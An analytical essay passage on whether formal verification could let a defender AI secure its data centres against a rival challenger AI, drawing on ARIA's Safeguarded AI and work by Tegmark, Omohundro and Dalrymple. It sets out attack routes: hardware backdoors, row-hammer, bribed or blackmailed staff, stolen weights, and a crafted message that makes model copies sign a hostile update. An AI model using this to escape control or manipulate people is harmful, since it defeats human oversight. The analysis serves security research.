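Existing proposals usually assume much of what a defender would have to formalize. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from a British government research agency, suggests several systems that teams could verify. One would manage a private network by deciding which devices may find and reach one another, from when a device joins until it loses access. The attacker model is demanding, since the attacker may already control one legitimate device, but the proposal treats the system that issues identities as trusted. Another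 suggestion, a verified server for encrypted web connections, leaves out the operating system, the hardware and side channels.

The defender also has to formalize authority, which is particularly awkward. In the proof, an update is authorized if it has the right signatures. The first keys probably date from a time when people ran the data centres on unverified machines. If somebody copied seven keys then, the challenger could buy them and sign its own updates. Replacing the keys may not help, because the new keys get their authority from the old ones.

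#### Chips that differ from their design

A proof about a processor's design doesn't show that the processor in the rack was built that way. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that adds a hidden capacitor, a tiny store of electric charge, to a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. The design files are unchanged, so every proof about them remains valid.

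Detailed inspection usually destroys a chip, so the defender could inspect only a sample of its chips. If ten chips in a batch of 10,000 have a back door and the defender takes apart 100, it has only about a 10% chance of finding one. It could build its own factory instead, but it would have to use machines that somebody else made.

#### Repairs and staff

Whoever replaces a failed disk has physical access to the hardware. Some devices erase their keys when they detect tampering, which protects the keys from theft. But as Tegmark and Omohundro note, this also gives attackers a way to disable the device. A challenger that could trigger the detectors in every data centre at once could erase the defender's keys. The specification therefore has to balance the risk of stolen keys against the risk of erased keys, and the right balance depends on which loss the defender considers worse.

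If people carry out the repairs, the model has to include those people. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests doing this without predicting anybody's behaviour. The model lists a set of actions each person might take, and the proof has to hold for all of them. For example, a technician might replace the right disk, replace the wrong one, or copy a disk and take it home.

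A proof that holds for a whole set of possible staff behavior can cover a bribed technician as well as a careless one. But if the set includes everyone on the staff working for the challenger, there may be nothing left to prove, so the defender has to rule that out, perhaps by assuming that at most two people at any site work for the challenger. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so a capable challenger would try to make this assumption false.

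#### The defender's own neural network

The learned part of the defender is the hardest to specify. Tegmark and Omohundro expected that powerful AI systems with proofs would generally not be neural networks. They expected AI tools to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that can be verified. Nobody has done this for a leading AI model, so the defender would probably have to treat its own neural network as a component that might do anything.

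ARIA suggests two verified systems that fit this approach. In one, everything an AI model produces must pass through a fixed series of checks before it can have any effect. In the other, each AI agent can use only the tools, files and connections for which it holds an explicit permission, so an agent taken over by an attacker gains no new powers. ARIA says the first proof would show that every output gets checked, but not that the checks are right. For example, if the network can sign updates, the proof can ensure that it signs them only through the proper channel, but the network could still sign one it shouldn't.

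### The arithmetic of assumptions

Suppose the complete list comes to 200 assumptions, each with a 99.5% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If each of the 200 items has a 99.99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true rises to 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98. To be 99% sure of the whole list, the defender would need to be about 99.995% sure of each item, which allows one mistake in 20,000. People can rarely judge that reliably whether a factory followed a design or a technician is honest.

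This gets harder the longer the guarantee must last. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step. If a proof shows that a system meets its specification in the model, the system should meet it in the real world for *n* steps with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With one step per hour and an *ε* of one in a million, that minimum falls from 99.1% for a year to about 42% for a century.

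The assumptions are probably not independent. If all ten data centres use the same processor, one mistake about that processor may make dozens of assumptions false together. Without knowing how the assumptions are related, the defender can conclude only that the chance that all 200 are true is between 0 and 99.5%. It would be 99.5% if they were always all true or all false, and zero if no two were ever false at the same time, because the 200 separate 0.5% chances of being false would then add up to 100%.

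The challenger matters more than the exact total. A bridge with a 0.5% chance of a hidden crack may stand for decades even if the crack is there, but a challenger would look for the crack and load the bridge at that point. A challenger can also make some assumptions false. Memory cells almost never change by accident in ordinary use, but a row-hammer attack deliberately changes them. Omohundro uses this attack to show what can happen when an adversary acts on a layer below the one that a guarantee describes. He says the problem has got worse as memory has become denser, and that attackers are winning. An error rate measured in normal operation is therefore a poor guide to how a machine will behave under attack.

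The figure of 0.37 may still be too pessimistic, because a false assumption doesn't always give the challenger a way in. For example, the challenger might be unable to exploit a sensor that is less accurate than its specification. But the calculation covers only assumptions that somebody has listed, and a missing one could be worse than any of the 200.

### The case for provable security

Tegmark and Omohundro mainly argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They also draw on Kurt Gödel's proof that any statement that holds under every interpretation of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, they reason, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find out how.

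A machine with just 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, far too many to check one by one, so the defender has good reason to want a proof. A proof may exist but be too hard to find. Even if the defender finds one, it applies only to the model, so the real machine may still violate the proved property.

The forum post *How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* argues, more practically, that unhackable systems are "very possible" because vulnerabilities come from coding mistakes and broken assumptions, which somebody has to introduce. That is true of a buffer overflow, but a specification can have omissions that nobody introduced, and they remain until someone notices them.

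Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader approach, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves how well the AI system meets the specification in that model. They rank specifications from 0, for none at all, to 7, for one that captures everything people might want in every situation. They don't claim that level 7 is necessary. The model can also be incomplete, as long as it covers every effect that matters to the specification, if necessary by overestimating the danger.

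They also anticipate the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions that could be wrong, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to threaten humanity would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be possible only if the world could be modeled accurately enough.

The first reply is convincing. The second is weaker when two AI systems compete, because the challenger might be the one with the accurate model. For example, it might understand some detail of the defender's memory chips better than the defender does.

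### Objections and newer proposals

Sceptics object that proofs are about symbols, whereas safety concerns physical things. Nobody sells a self-driving car with a proof that it won't crash, although carmakers use formal methods on parts of the software. Sceptics also doubt that people could measure the world accurately enough to apply a proof about it, or that buyers could tell whether a proof describes the machine they are buying. Many of their examples involve human bodies and societies. Tegmark and Omohundro imagined machines that would make DNA only after proving it harmless. Such a proof would require predicting what a new virus does to a person.

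The defender has an easier problem because it has to predict its own computers, which engineers design to be predictable, and it doesn't have to prove that its actions will be good for anyone else. But the objection that a proof may not match the actual machine still applies in full, as the hidden capacitor shows.

A more mathematical objection relies on Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). Supporters reply that nobody has to verify every program, because engineers can design theirs to be verifiable. This works if the defender rejects every update that it can't prove safe. But the defender would then reject some harmless improvements too, and a challenger without this rule might improve faster.

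Speed has been less of a problem than many people expected. *Provably Safe AI*, an August 2024 post by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, predicted that within two years an AI tool might be able to produce a verified program in an afternoon from a description of the requirements. The Signal proofs took four weeks, but they were much larger than most such programs would need. In a talk with the same title, Tegmark describes a division of labour in which a person writes the specification, AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects them. The proofs of 2026 worked in roughly this way, which makes whoever writes the specification responsible for anything it omits.

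The British programme has changed direction as AI has improved. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should be used only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said that AI had progressed faster than he expected and named a verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 statement of its aims, Ammann says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

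ARIA argues that in "pure cyber", meaning attacks carried out entirely by sending bits through wires, attackers have the advantage today only because of how people build software. According to ARIA, if engineers specified everything a system could do and proved that it did nothing else, there would be "nothing left for the attacker to find". As evidence, it cites HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified vehicle software, including a helicopter's, withstood determined attempts to break in.

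The definition of pure cyber leaves out deception, wrong settings, tampering by suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the damage involves something else. A defender with few employees and suppliers would avoid much of that other damage, but not all of it.

ARIA also accepts that a specification may be incomplete and that its assumptions may fail in practice. It therefore planned to pay a separate team to attack the systems it funds. In each eight-week cycle, the builders would spend six weeks writing and verifying a system while the attackers watched. The attackers would then have a week to break it, and the last week would be for deciding what to change. An AI defender could use copies of itself as the attackers, but they might overlook the same things it does.

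In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a sceptic supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on making AI itself safe. Sceptics and advocates of formal verification now seem fairly close on software, but they disagree more about how much of the remaining danger a proof could ever cover.

### What each side could do

The defender's greatest advantage is that it can remove whatever it can't specify. It could accept only messages of exactly 1,000 bytes with four numerical fields, run a single program on each processor, and replace technicians with simple verified robots. Each change would shorten the list of assumptions. Removing 150 of the 200 assumptions in the calculation above would raise the chance that all the assumptions are true from 37% to about 78%, with each remaining one still 99.5% likely to be true.

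An AI defender can't remove every connection to the outside world. If it cut every cable, it would be very hard to attack over a network, but it couldn't trade, learn about its rival or do anything useful for people outside. It would also still need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Meanwhile, the challenger could buy chips and power stations, persuade governments, and grow until it could attack by force.

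The challenger needs to find only one omission in the defender's specification, and might know something about physics or software that the defender doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues answer part of this worry by arguing that our best theories of physics are completely accurate in certain domains, so a proof based on them could be trusted if it also showed that the system stays within those domains. They admit that such proofs would take immense computation.

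In past surprises, however, people already knew the physics and the hardware design but hadn't worked out what an attacker could do with them. Row-hammer depends on well-understood electrical effects in memory chips, and Spectre used features that processor designers had added on purpose. A more capable challenger might be better at finding such attacks, even if both sides knew the same physics.

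### Preventing loss of control instead of every breach

The defender may not need to keep the challenger out of every machine. A weaker goal is that the challenger never gains control of the whole system, and that the defender can repair whatever it loses. ARIA also aims for this kind of containment, using verified barriers to limit the damage from successful attacks.

If seven of the ten data centres must sign an update, a challenger that controls six can't install its own code. But it needs only four to block every update, including repairs, because that leaves just six honest data centres to sign. Requiring nine signatures would make it harder for a challenger to install its own code, but it could then block repairs with only two data centres.

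The specification could therefore require that the challenger never control more than three data centres at once. Whether this is achievable depends partly on speed. Suppose the defender needs five hours to notice an intruder and cut it off. If the intruder needs two hours to get from one data centre to the next, it will hold three by then, and the defender can still repair them. If it needs only one hour, it will hold at least five. Ammann recommends checking, while a system runs, whether observations still fit the model. This could reveal an attack early, but only if the attack changes something the defender measures.

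Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman rely on similar methods in *AGI and Lock-In*, an essay on whether advanced AI could keep an institution's goals fixed for a very long time. They argue that an AI-run institution could store many copies of its goals and correct errors by comparing them. This works very well against accidents. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of damage, the chance that most of them are damaged is about one in 100,000. But if all five run the same software, a single flaw may let an attacker change them all in the same way, so comparing them would reveal nothing. The essay's case is strongest for an institution that most of the world's powers have agreed to defend, which might be able to stop a serious challenger from being built.

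The defender could make its data centres less alike by running different programs for the same job. AI can write ten such programs much more cheaply than people could. A buffer overflow in one would probably not appear in the others, and if the programs are verified, none of them should have one. But ten programs written to one specification can still share a flaw that the specification doesn't rule out, such as a timing leak.

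Containment also protects secrets less well than it protects code. The defender can reinstall its code from a clean copy and replace a stolen key, but it can't take back its weights once the challenger has copied them. The challenger could then test millions of attacks on the copy on its own machines, without being noticed, and use only one that worked. To prevent this, the defender would have to keep its complete weights secret at every site, or split them so that no site held all of them.

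An incomplete specification could be enough, provided its gaps don't let the challenger get past several barriers at once. The small core that checks signatures, restores machines and guards the weights would need a much better specification than everything else. Specifying that core well is more realistic than specifying ten data centres in full detail, and the core is closer to the devices people have already verified.

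The signatures remain a weak point. If every data centre uses a copy of the same neural network to decide what to sign, the ten signatures are not independent. A message that caused one copy to sign the challenger's update would probably work on the others. The verified core would then count ten valid signatures and install the update, as its specification requires.
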